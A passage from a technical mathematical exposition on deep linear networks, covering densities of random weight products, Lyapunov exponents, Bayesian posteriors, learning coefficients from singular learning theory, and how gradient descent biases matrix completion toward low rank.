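where $s$ runs along a vertical line in the complex plane, to the right of zero. The integral, including the factor $1/(2\pi i)$, is a Meijer G-function. At $N=1$ it is $e^{-x^2/2}$, and at $N=2$ it is $2K_0(|x|)$. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) credits the general result to Springer and Thompson in 1970.

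By the formula, depth concentrates the density near zero, where it grows like $(\log 1/|x|)^{N-1}$. The variance of the product stays at 1 only because of rare large values. For a standard normal weight $w$, $\log |w|$ averages $-0.635$, so a typical product of ten such weights has size about 0.002.

For matrices, Akemann, Ipsen and Kieburg (2013), in *Products of Rectangular Random Matrices*, found the joint density of the squared singular values $s_1,\dots,s_d$ when the weights are complex. They replaced the layers by the partial products $W_1$, $W_2W_1$ and so on, using the Jacobian factor above at each step. They then wrote each partial product in terms of its singular values and integrated out the unitary matrices with a known formula, the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral. For square layers the result is proportional to

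$$\prod_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)\;\det\big[G_b(s_a)\big]_{a,b=1}^d,\qquad G_b(s)=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int\Gamma(u)^{N-1}\,\Gamma(u+b-1)\,s^{-u}\,du .$$

Both the Vandermonde product and the determinant of the $G_b$ vanish when two singular values coincide, so the singular values repel each other. For real weights, the corresponding integral over orthogonal matrices has no known closed form, so this method gives no exact formula in that case.

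The difficulty disappears if we consider only the output $h = Xx$ for one input $x$, because the density of $h$ depends only on its length. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, expressed this density as a single Meijer G-function for any depth and layer widths. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) also derives the linear case. The tails become heavier with depth. The probability of an output larger than $t$ falls roughly like $\exp(-t^{2/N})$, up to constants. The penalty on singular values has the same power $2/N$.

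### Depth drives random products towards rank one

For $2\times2$ layers, we can work out how close a deep random product $X$ comes to rank 1 by following one vector. A matrix of independent standard normals turns any unit vector into a vector with independent standard normal entries. For a fixed unit vector $u$, the length of $Xu$ is therefore a product of $N$ independent lengths, one per layer. The determinant of $X$ is the product of the layers' determinants. Each layer's determinant is, up to sign, the length of the first column times the distance of the second column from the line through the first. That distance is the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

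By the law of large numbers, the logarithms of these products grow in proportion to $N$. The limits of $\frac1N\log\sigma_i$ are called Lyapunov exponents. Newman (1986), in *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents*, calculated them for real Gaussian matrices of any width. As Forrester (2012) states in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, they are

$$\gamma_i = \frac12\Big(\log2+\psi\Big(\frac{d-i+1}{2}\Big)\Big),$$

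where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. For $d=2$ this gives $\gamma_1 = 0.058$ and $\gamma_2 = -0.635$, and their difference is exactly $\log2$. On average each extra layer doubles the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$.

There is also an exact statement at finite depth. Averaged over all directions of $u$, the logarithm of the length of $Xu$ is $\log\frac{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}{2}$. Combining this with the determinant shows that

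$$R = \frac{(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

has a geometric mean of exactly $2^{N+2}$. $R$ is 4 when the singular values are equal and close to $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ when they are very different. A typical ratio is therefore about 30 at depth 3 and about 4,000 at depth 10. The spread is large. From the variances in Forrester (2015), *Asymptotics of Finite System Lyapunov Exponents for Some Random Matrix Ensembles*, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of about $1.28\sqrt N$ for large $N$. At depth 10, single draws commonly miss the typical value by a factor of several dozen.

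In wider networks, the two smallest singular values still separate by a factor of 2 per layer, but the two largest separate much more slowly. The difference $\gamma_1-\gamma_2$ is approximately $1/(2d)$, so at width 100 it takes about 137 layers to double $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2020) proves that, with high probability, this ratio is at least $e^{cN/d}$ for some constant $c>0$ when the depth $N$ is much larger than $d\log d$.

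They also described the distribution of all the singular values. If the weights have variance $1/d$ and the width $d$ and depth $N$ are both large, the numbers $\sigma_i^{2/N}$ are spread almost uniformly between 0 and 1. At width 100 and depth 50, about 17 of the 100 singular values should exceed 0.01. The number of non-negligible singular values is roughly proportional to $d/N$, so a random product has low rank only if its depth is large compared with its width.

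By this measure, a product of three random layers of width 20 is far from rank 1, since each layer separates the two largest singular values by only about 2.7%. The training runs on the $20\times20$ diagonal problem ended near rank 1 at depths where a typical random product is not close to rank 1. Shallow networks can still prefer low rank if the data require a matrix much larger than the weights typically produce, because the penalty $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$ then matters more than how typical draws behave.

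### Width weakens the preference

So far the hidden layers have had the same width as the input and output. Now keep $X$ a $2\times2$ matrix but give every hidden layer width $n$. The same calculation, with vectors of length $n$ inside the network, gives the geometric mean of $R$ as

$$8\,e^{(N-1)g_n},\qquad g_n = \tfrac12\Big[\psi\Big(\frac n2\Big)-\psi\Big(\frac{n-1}2\Big)\Big] .$$

| Hidden width $n$ | 3 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
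|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4,096 | $5\times10^{30}$ |
| 3 | 14.8 | 127 | $1\times10^{14}$ |
| 10 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 2,650 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| Infinite | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The value 8 is for a single $2\times2$ matrix of independent normals. With very wide hidden layers, a product of fixed depth behaves like such a matrix. For two layers, this is because the rows of $W_2W_1/\sqrt n$, given $W_1$, are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $W_1^TW_1/n$ (taking $\tau=1$), which approaches the identity as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. According to *The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian* (2021), no test can reliably distinguish the scaled product from one Gaussian matrix when every hidden width is large compared with the number of entries in the product.

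In the limit, the density of $X$ depends only on the sum of its squared entries. The $2\times 2$ identity and a rank-1 matrix with singular values $\sqrt2$ and 0 then have the same density, so the preference for low rank disappears.

Convergence is slower in the tails. For a network with one output and two hidden layers of width 100, the first correction calculated by Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan raises the density by 1.5% at zero but by about 80% at four standard deviations. They also showed that no finite number of these corrections reproduces the heavy tails of the exact density. A single narrow layer between wide ones makes the density resemble that of a narrow network.

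The choice of scale can also bring the nuclear norm back in wide networks. Suppose $X = W_2W_1/n$, with standard normal weights, so that a typical $X$ shrinks as the network widens. For a fixed matrix $X$ the density then behaves like $e^{-n\sum_i I(\sigma_i)}$ for large $n$, where

$$I(\sigma) = \tfrac12\Big(q-1-\log q+\frac{\sigma^2}{q}\Big),\qquad q = \tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1+4\sigma^2}\big).$$

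For small $\sigma$ this is close to $\sigma^2/2$, as for a Gaussian matrix. For large $\sigma$ it grows linearly, as the nuclear norm does. Width therefore removes the penalty on the nuclear norm only if the solutions have the size that random weights typically produce.

### Bayesian deep linear networks

A Bayesian treats the distribution of random weights as a prior, which describes what to expect before seeing data. In a network without noise, keeping only the weights that fit the training data perfectly gives the posterior. The posterior for $X$ is then the Gaussian-weighted volume, restricted to the $X$ that fit the data perfectly.

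*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) calculates this posterior exactly for networks with one output, again with Meijer G-functions. The end-to-end matrix is then a row vector $\theta$. With $P$ training examples in more than $P$ dimensions, the data fix the part of $\theta$ in the directions spanned by the inputs, which is $\theta_*$, the shortest vector that fits the data. The posterior is symmetric in the remaining directions, so $\theta_*$ gives the average prediction at every depth, and depth affects only how far predictions spread around that average.

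The spread depends on depth because hidden layers give the entries of $\theta$ a common random scale. Without hidden layers the entries are independent, and the data reveal nothing about unseen directions. With hidden layers, a large $\theta_*$ is evidence that the whole vector is large. Each hidden layer of width $n$ adds about $2/n$ to the prior variance of the logarithm of the squared scale, and $P$ examples determine that logarithm with an error variance of about $2/P$. For $L$ hidden layers the ratio of these variances is

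$$\lambda = \frac{LP}{n},$$

which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective posterior depth. They proved that $\lambda$ alone controls the posterior when depth and dataset are large but both are small compared with the width.

For example, suppose $\theta_*$ has 4 times the squared length per direction that the prior predicts. With $\lambda$ near zero, the posterior squared length per unseen direction stays at the prior's value of 1. Their equations give 2.2 at $\lambda=1$, 3.6 at $\lambda=10$ and 3.9 at $\lambda=100$. In the limit of large $\lambda$, the unseen directions have the same squared length per direction as the seen ones.

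This limiting posterior is also the one that a shallow network gives after we choose the prior variance to maximise the evidence, the probability density that the model assigns to the training data. Hanin and Zlokapa call the predictions of infinitely deep networks optimal in this sense, although the error of the average prediction is the same at every depth. The result also holds only if the weight variance is exactly one over the width of the layer's input. A variance 10% larger would multiply the expected squared length of $\theta$ by about 14,000 over 100 layers.

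The theorem cannot test low-rank bias, because a nonzero row vector always has rank 1. For that we need several outputs. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, showed that with $d$ outputs and hidden layers wider than $d$, the end-to-end matrix has the same distribution as

$$U_L^T\cdots U_1^T Z,$$

up to a constant. Here $Z$ has independent normal entries and each $U_\ell$ is a random $d\times d$ matrix. The hidden widths enter only through the distribution of the $U$'s, so two outputs and three hidden layers of width 1,000 require only three $2\times2$ matrices besides $Z$.

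If the product of the $U$'s is nearly singular, the outputs are strongly correlated and $X$ is close to low rank. Data can make such products more probable, and Bassetti and colleagues give the exact reweighting for squared loss. In the usual wide limit this effect vanishes because $U_\ell^TU_\ell$ approaches the identity whatever the data. With outputs scaled down further, as in $W_2W_1/n$, these matrices converge to values that depend on the inputs and labels. The theorems give the posterior but do not establish when it concentrates on low-rank $X$.

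Recent work has moved towards nonlinear networks. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) recovers and extends expansions in the same parameter $LP/n$ for networks with specially scaled nonlinearities. For linear networks, *Lecture notes* (2026) describes a calculation in which learning about the hidden layers from data changes the generalisation error only at second order or higher.

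### Random starts, sampling and gradient descent

The Gaussian-weighted volume describes $X$ exactly at random initialisation. Restricted to the $X$ that fit the data, it also describes guess and check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the data. The effects of depth and width on the volume also appear in guess and check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check generalises better with depth and worse with width.

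Langevin sampling, which trains with a weight penalty and equal noise in every weight, also reaches this distribution if it runs long enough. But a small penalty acts so slowly along the fibre that a run can fit the data long before it has sampled the fibre.

Gradient descent without noise starts from this distribution but does not sample from it afterwards. Consider the $2\times2$ completion problem at depth 2, with starting weights of standard deviation 0.01. Every perfect fit has a nuclear norm of at least 2, so its density under the starting distribution contains a factor of at most $e^{-20{,}000}$. Guess and check would therefore find a fit extremely rarely, whereas gradient descent moves the weights to one by following the slope of the loss.

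## The volume of nearly correct weight configurations

Guess and check needs a tolerance, because random weights fit the data exactly with probability zero. The near-solution volume measures how many weight configurations a given tolerance admits. For a loss $E$ with minimum zero and a bounded region $\Omega$ of weight space, it is

$$V(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{vol}\{w\in\Omega : E(w)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

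Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, describes how this volume shrinks. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, present the result,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1}\qquad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0 .$$

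The rational number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the positive integer $m$ is its multiplicity. Here $\lambda$ no longer stands for a singular value of a layer. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more volume at small $\varepsilon$. For the same $\lambda$, a larger $m$ means more volume.

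An isolated minimum at the bottom of an ordinary quadratic bowl in $D$ dimensions has $\lambda = D/2$. Flat directions lower this number.

### Scalar weights

Take two scalar weights between $-1$ and 1, with loss $(w_2w_1-x)^2$. The loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when the product lies within $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the area of this band is approximately $4\delta\log(1/x)$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$. At $x=0$ the area is

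$$4\delta\Big(1+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

so $\lambda$ is still $\tfrac12$ but $m=2$. The extra logarithm comes from the point where the two axes cross. At $\delta=0.001$ the band for $x=0$ has 11 times the area of the band for $x=0.5$, and at $\delta=10^{-6}$ it has 21 times the area.

For $N$ scalar layers and $x=0$, we can read both numbers from an integral:

$$\int_{[-1,1]^N}|w_1\cdots w_N|^{2s}\,dw = \Big(\frac{2}{2s+1}\Big)^N .$$

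In general, the integral of $E^s$ becomes infinite as $s$ decreases to $-\lambda$, and $m$ is the order of the pole there. Here the pole is at $s=-\tfrac12$ and has order $N$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=N$. For nonzero $x$, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$ at every depth.

The law describes a limit, and deep networks can be far from it even at small $\varepsilon$. With ten layers and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, 84% of the cube has a loss below $\varepsilon$, but the law's leading term gives only 10%.

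### The coefficients for matrices

Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, treated the case of two layers. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates a later formula for any depth and any layer sizes. Let the loss be the squared distance from the end-to-end matrix to a target $B$ of rank $d-k$. For $N$ layers of width $d$, Aoyagi's formula becomes

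$$\lambda = \frac{d^2-k^2}{2}+\frac{a(N-a)+(N+1)k^2}{4N},\qquad m = a(N-a)+1,$$

where $a = k-N(\lceil k/N\rceil-1)$ and $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up. When the depth is at least $k$, this simplifies to

$$\lambda=\frac{d^2}{2}-\frac{k(k-1)}{4},\qquad m=k(N-k)+1 .$$

Adding biases to the layers raises $\lambda$ by half the number of outputs and leaves $m$ unchanged.

For two $2\times2$ layers the formula gives the following values.

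| Rank of $B$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | $\varepsilon^2$ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | $\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| 0 | 3/2 | 1 | $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ |

We can check each row by hand, again with $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $B$ is invertible, the four entries of the product vary independently near $B$. Each has to lie within about $\delta$ of its target, so the volume is of order $\delta^4$.

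If $B$ has rank 1, a change of basis splits the problem into three such entries and one product of two scalars that must be near zero. The three entries contribute $\delta^3$ and the product contributes $\delta\log(1/\delta)$.

Take $B=0$. If both singular values of $W_1$ are of order 1, all four entries of $W_2$ must be of order $\delta$, so these $W_1$ contribute a volume of order $\delta^4$. If the smaller singular value of $W_1$ is below $\delta$, each row of $W_2$ can move freely in one direction, so $W_2$ has a volume of order $\delta^2$ available. Such $W_1$ occupy a fraction of order $\delta$ of the region, so they contribute a volume of order $\delta^3 = \varepsilon^{3/2}$.

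Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi calculated the codimension of the fibre independently and, by comparing it with Aoyagi's formula, found that $\lambda$ is exactly half the codimension. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ vanishes on two lines of codimension 1, but its learning coefficient is $\tfrac14$ rather than $\tfrac12$. Because deep linear networks attain the bound, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular".

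Their printed formula for the multiplicity omits the final $+1$. For two scalar layers at $x=0$ it gives 1 instead of 2, and for an invertible matrix it gives 0, although a pole must have order at least 1.

Depth lowers the coefficient of a low-rank target, but only by a limited amount. The next table gives the coefficient for a $100\times100$ target of rank 5. A full-rank target has $\lambda=5{,}000$ at every depth.

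| Depth | $\lambda$ at rank 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,872 |
| 3 | 3,496 |
| 10 | 2,970 |
| 95 or more | 2,767.5 |

A model restricted to matrices of rank 5 would have $\lambda=487.5$, half the number of parameters needed to specify such a matrix. The deep network's bias toward low rank is much weaker than that restriction.

### The Bayesian free energy

A Bayesian learner gives each weight configuration a probability proportional to its prior density times the likelihood of the data. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, and let $E$ be the average negative log-likelihood per example, measured from its minimum. If we ignore random fluctuations in the data, the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-nE}$. The total weight of the solutions near the minimum is then

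$$\int e^{-nE(w)}\,dw = \int e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dV(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^{\lambda}} .$$

Minus the logarithm of this weight is the Bayesian free energy. If the best loss in a region is $E_0$ instead of zero, it becomes

$$F_n = nE_0+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\dots,$$

where the omitted terms stay bounded as $n$ grows. Watanabe proved that this expansion also holds for real, fluctuating data, with $E_0$ measured on the training set.

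Dividing by $n$ gives an expression of the form $E-S/\beta$, where $n$ replaces $\beta$ and $\log V(1/n)$ replaces the orbit entropy. The relevant volume for a Bayesian learner is therefore the volume at a loss tolerance of about $1/n$.

If the data eventually determine $X$, the learner converges to the true matrix whatever its rank, and the coefficient $\lambda$ determines how quickly. Aoyagi's expansion implies that after $n$ examples, the expected excess error on the next one is approximately $\lambda/n$. For three layers of width 100 and 100,000 examples, this error is 0.035 if the true matrix has rank 5 and 0.050 if it has full rank.

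With less data, a simpler matrix that fits slightly worse can have the lower free energy. Suppose the true matrix has full rank but is close to one of rank 5. Learning the full matrix increases the second term of the free energy by $1{,}504\log n$. The full matrix still has the lower free energy if it reduces the average loss by more than 1.4 at 10,000 examples, or by more than 0.02 at a million. The rank with the lowest free energy therefore tends to rise with more data.

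These thresholds are only approximate. The expansion applies near a minimum of the loss, but in this example the best rank-5 approximation is a saddle point, because increasing one of the missing singular values lowers the loss.

### Comparison with the orbit entropy

Unlike the orbit entropy, the exponent $\lambda$ can compare matrices of different ranks, because near-solution volumes all have the same dimension.

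The exponent also does not depend on how we measure distance between weights, whereas the orbit entropy does. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the exponent unchanged, and Aoyagi shows that any smooth prior that is positive at the solutions gives the same $\lambda$ and $m$.

But $\lambda$ depends only on the rank and the layer sizes. It is the same for the $2\times2$ identity and for a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1. At any depth, it is also the same for ranks $d$ and $d-1$. Differences between matrices of the same rank appear in the constant $C$. With a Gaussian prior and an invertible $B$, $C$ is the Gaussian-weighted volume at $B$ times the volume of a unit ball in the space of matrices.

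### Matrix completion

For matrix completion, we compare perfect fits to the same incomplete data. To find the coefficient in the diagonal problem, let $A=W_N\cdots W_2$, so that $X=AW_1$. The diagonal entry $X_{ii}$ is the product of row $i$ of $A$ and column $i$ of $W_1$. At a perfect fit with $X_{ii}\neq0$, row $i$ of $A$ is nonzero, so we can change $X_{ii}$ by changing column $i$ of $W_1$. Each diagonal entry uses a different column of $W_1$, so we can adjust the entries independently.

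The perfect fits therefore form a smooth surface of codimension $d$ in weight space, with $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$ everywhere. In the $20\times20$ problem, $\lambda=10$ at every perfect fit, whether $X$ has rank 1 or rank 20, so the exponent does not explain why the training runs end near rank 1.

The constant still varies between fits and grows near low rank, but not enough to concentrate the volume there. Within a bounded region at depth 3, the fraction of near-solution weight configurations, by volume, whose product lies within a distance $s$ of the rank-1 fits shrinks like $s^{241}$, up to logarithms. The exponent would be 361 for a single layer and 190 for a network with at least 19 layers. A Bayesian learner with a broad prior would almost never find a matrix close to rank 1 in this problem, however precisely the diagonal was specified. A narrow prior could change this, but only through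 its penalty on large weights.

### Estimating the coefficient

Lau and colleagues defined a local version of the coefficient by restricting the volume to a small ball around one minimum. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the coefficient of a larger region is the smallest of its local coefficients.

The local coefficient can vary within a single fibre. An example is the fibre of the zero matrix for two $2\times2$ layers. Near weights with $W_1=0$ and $W_2$ invertible, the product is small only if $W_1$ is small, so the coefficient is 2. Near weights where both layers are zero, it is $\tfrac32$.

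To estimate the local coefficient, Lau and colleagues sample weights near a trained solution with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta E}$. The integral of this factor is proportional to $(n\beta)^{-\lambda}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Differentiating the logarithm of the integral shows that the average loss of the sampled weights exceeds the minimum by approximately $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the measured excess by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of $\lambda$. They use $\beta=1/\log n$, so with a million examples and $\lambda=3{,}496$, the expected excess is about 0.048.

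Deep linear networks are useful for testing the estimator because their exact coefficients are known. Furman and Lau (2024) obtained accurate estimates in networks with up to 100 million weights. They also confirmed that rescaling the weights in ways that preserve the network's function does not change the estimates, as the theory requires.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five sampling algorithms on such networks. Each estimate used a million examples and 50,000 sampling steps, and each experiment covered 100 learning problems. The largest networks had up to 40 layers and widths from 500 to 3,000. The most reliable algorithms at this scale adapted the step size separately for each weight. The standard method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds Gaussian noise to minibatch gradient steps. Many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average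 error was near zero.

The errors also depended on the point in the fibre where sampling began. In networks with at most about 10,000 weights, the standard method was accurate at typical solutions but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones, where the layers and all their partial products have the same rank as the target. The adaptive methods gave estimates that were too high at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for these overestimates.

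No existing theorem guarantees that these samplers converge in a deep linear network. The loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than the distance from the solution. At any fixed step size, a sampler that strays far enough from the solution overshoots by more at each step. The standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient does not grow this fast. The estimates work in practice because the samplers usually stay near their starting point, but nobody has proved why they stay there.

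### Coefficients during training

Most work that tracks the coefficient during training uses nonlinear networks. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. This is consistent with a preference for larger volumes, but these settings also change the strength of other forces, such as the bias towards small gradients that finite steps produce.

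Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, apply the same theory to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to generalise only after much longer training. They interpret this as a move between two groups of solutions with different coefficients. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Their theorem implies that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian learner moves from simple policies with poor results to complex policies with better ones. They observed the same order during SGD training in a small grid world.

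A similar order during training does not show that training samples solutions by volume. Deep linear networks started from small weights also move from low rank to high rank, and here we can calculate the cause. For two balanced layers aligned with the target, Corlouer and colleagues give the known equation

$$\dot w = 2(s-w)w$$

for a singular value $w$ growing towards its target $s$. It reaches half its target at time

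$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\log\Big(\frac{s}{w_0}-1\Big),$$

where $w_0$ is its starting value. With $w_0=0.001$, a target of 2 takes 1.9 units of time and a target of 1 takes 3.5. Reducing $w_0$ to $10^{-6}$ increases these times to 3.6 and 6.9.

This equation uses the exact expected loss, which corresponds to infinitely many examples. A Bayesian learner with that much data would already have determined both singular values, but gradient flow still spends time near rank 1. The delay depends on the starting weights and the slopes of the loss, not on $\lambda$ or $m$.

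How noisy training compares with a Bayesian learner depends on the kind of noise. Corlouer and colleagues found that label noise gives each singular value an approximately Boltzmann stationary distribution, with probability proportional to the exponential of minus a multiple of the loss. Their result assumes balanced weights aligned with the target, so it does not describe how training explores the rest of the fibre. They also describe earlier work in which SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a flat direction because its noise weakens there. Other researchers found that in deep linear networks, SGD noise cannot move the weights from a lower rank to a higher one, whereas equal noise in every weight can.

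## Noiseless gradient descent compared with the volumes on two small problems

Balanced gradient flow can favour low rank without noise, and the explanation needs no volume. When $X$ moves, its singular value $\sigma_i$ changes at the rate $u_i^T\dot Xv_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the matching singular vectors. The operator $\mathcal A_X$ in the training equation multiplies $u_iv_i^T$ by $N\sigma_i^{2-2/N}$, so

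$$\dot\sigma_i = -N\,\sigma_i^{2-2/N}\;u_i^TE'(X)v_i .$$

Arora and colleagues derived this equation in 2019. The last factor, with its minus sign, is the downhill slope of the loss in the direction of $\sigma_i$. At depth 1 the factor in front of it is 1 for every singular value. At depth 3 it is 3 for a singular value of 1 and 0.0003 for a singular value of 0.001, so if the slopes are equal, the larger value changes 10,000 times as fast.

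The singular vectors also rotate during training, which changes the slopes. The equation is easy to integrate only when the singular vectors of $X$ align with those of $E'(X)$. Arora and colleagues proved that at depth 2 or more, singular vectors that have stopped rotating must be aligned in this way. In two completion tasks, one with film ratings, they found approximate alignment at depth 2 as long as $X$ was still changing.

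### An aligned example

The loss for a $2\times2$ matrix $X$ is $\tfrac12(X_{11}+\tfrac12X_{22}-1)^2$, and gradient descent starts from $0.001$ times the identity. $X$ stays diagonal, and the slope of the loss in $\sigma_1 = X_{11}$ is always twice the slope in $\sigma_2 = X_{22}$.

At depth 2, $\log\sigma_i$ grows at twice its slope, so $\log\sigma_2$ grows half as much as $\log\sigma_1$, which gives $\sigma_2=\sqrt{0.001\,\sigma_1}$. At depth 3, $\sigma_i^{-1/3}$ falls at a rate equal to the slope. While $\sigma_1^{-1/3}$ falls from 10 to about 1, $\sigma_2^{-1/3}$ falls only from 10 to about 5.5. Training stops when $\sigma_1+\tfrac12\sigma_2=1$.

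| Depth | Final $\sigma_1$ | Final $\sigma_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.006 |

At depth 3, $\sigma_2$ could not exceed 0.008 in this example, however large $\sigma_1$ became. Arora and colleagues found a ceiling like this at every depth above 2, and it falls as depth increases.

When the slopes are equal, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller stays constant at depth 2 but grows at depth 3 if the starting values differ. At depth 3, if the values start at 0.001 and 0.0001, the smaller one is still about 0.0005 when the larger one reaches 1.

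### Incremental learning

In larger problems these speeds lead to incremental learning, in which a network that starts near zero acquires its singular values one or a few at a time. Arora and colleagues saw this when they completed a rank-5 $100\times100$ matrix from 2,000 entries. Each singular value grew slowly at first and then quickly, and the change was sharper in deeper networks.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020), by Li, Luo and Lyu, describes the process as greedy low-rank learning. From a tiny initialization, $X$ first approaches a good rank-1 fit, then leaves it in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and approaches a rank-2 fit, and so on. These intermediate fits are saddle points of the loss. Cao, Qian and colleagues proved in *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2022)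 that, when training uses finite steps, reconstructing a matrix of rank $R$ takes $R$ escapes from saddle points.

Menon reports that the effective rank in completion experiments stays constant for long periods and then suddenly drops by about 1. The number of learned directions can grow even as the effective rank falls, because effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values and decreases when a few of them outgrow the rest.

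Shin and Yun point out a gap in the 2019 argument, whose claim about widening differences assumes that the singular vectors have already settled. Their 2026 theorems, discussed below, avoid this assumption for a family of starting points. Experiments have extended the pattern to classification. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies linear layers applied to features that training can adjust freely. With 16 classes, the average effective rank of the output matrix after long training fell steadily as layers were added. In another test, the network often reached a low-rank solution even though a higher-rank solution separated the classes by a larger margin.

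### The same operator sets the speeds and the volume

Small eigenvalues $h_{ij}$ of $\mathcal A_X$ both slow training and raise the end-to-end density $\rho$, so a link between low rank and high density does not show that volume is the cause.

Changing the speed of gradient descent can change the volume without changing where training ends. If the velocity of $X$ is multiplied by a positive function $c(X)$, then $X$ follows the same curve from any start to the same limit, only faster or slower. The new motion is steepest descent in the metric $g^N/c$, whose density is $\rho\,c^{-d^2/2}$. With $c=\rho^{2/d^2}$, this density equals 1 at every invertible matrix. Training with this uniform volume would thus give the same final matrices as the runs in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, including the clusters near rank 1. A similar rescaling of the metric on the balanced weights makes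 all orbit volumes equal. Neither volume can therefore cause noiseless training to end where it does, although either may still correlate with the endpoint.

The opposite experiment keeps the network and changes the direction of the steps. Natural gradient descent corrects each step so that the path of $X$ does not depend on how the layers parametrise it. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) compares it with ordinary gradient descent in matrix completion. At depth 2 or more, ordinary gradients also move the unobserved entries, which makes a bias towards low rank possible, while natural gradients leave those entries at their initial values. The fibres and the Euclidean volumes of their orbits are the same for both methods.

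### Problem A: two ones on the diagonal

Problem A is the familiar $2\times2$ completion problem. Take its fits

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\x&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad -1\le x\le1 .$$

Their singular values are $1+x$ and $1-x$, so they run from the identity at $x=0$ to rank 1 at $x=\pm1$.

At depth 2 the orbit length is $8\pi$ for all $|x|<1$. At greater depth it falls towards the ends of the segment, and its limit there, relative to the identity, is

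$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{2-2/N}}{N}} ,$$

which is 0.92 at depth 3 and 0.59 at depth 10. The end-to-end density behaves in the opposite way. At depth 2 it is $1/(4\sqrt{1-x^2})$, which diverges at rank 1. At $x=0.99$ it is 7 times its value at the identity, and at depth 3 it is 16 times as large.

Now start from $X=\epsilon I$ with balanced weights. $X$ remains a multiple $sI$ of the identity, and

$$\dot s=N s^{2-2/N}(1-s),$$

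so training ends at the identity at every depth. Menon asked whether any starts lead to minimisers of full rank, and this one does. It ends at the point of the segment with the lowest end-to-end density. The nuclear-norm theorem for commuting measurements, which Arora and colleagues extended to any depth, also predicts a fit with the smallest nuclear norm from such a start.

This start is exceptional because its two singular values are exactly equal. Shin and Yun studied layers with $\alpha$ on the diagonal and $\alpha/m$ everywhere else, where $m>1$. The loss gradient is then always a multiple of the identity, so both singular values have the same slope. At depth 2 their ratio never changes, and the final values are

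$$\sigma_1=\frac{(m+1)^2}{m^2+1},\qquad \sigma_2=\frac{(m-1)^2}{m^2+1},$$

whatever the scale $\alpha$. At depth 3 the difference $\sigma_2^{-1/3}-\sigma_1^{-1/3}$ never changes. It equals $2m/(\alpha(m^2-1))$ at the start, so it is large when $\alpha$ is small. Together with $\sigma_1+\sigma_2=2$ at the end of training, it determines the result.

| $m$ | $\alpha$ | Final singular values, depth 2 | Final singular values, depth 3 |
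|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.20, 0.80 | 1.96, 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.20, 0.80 | 2.00, 0.0001 |
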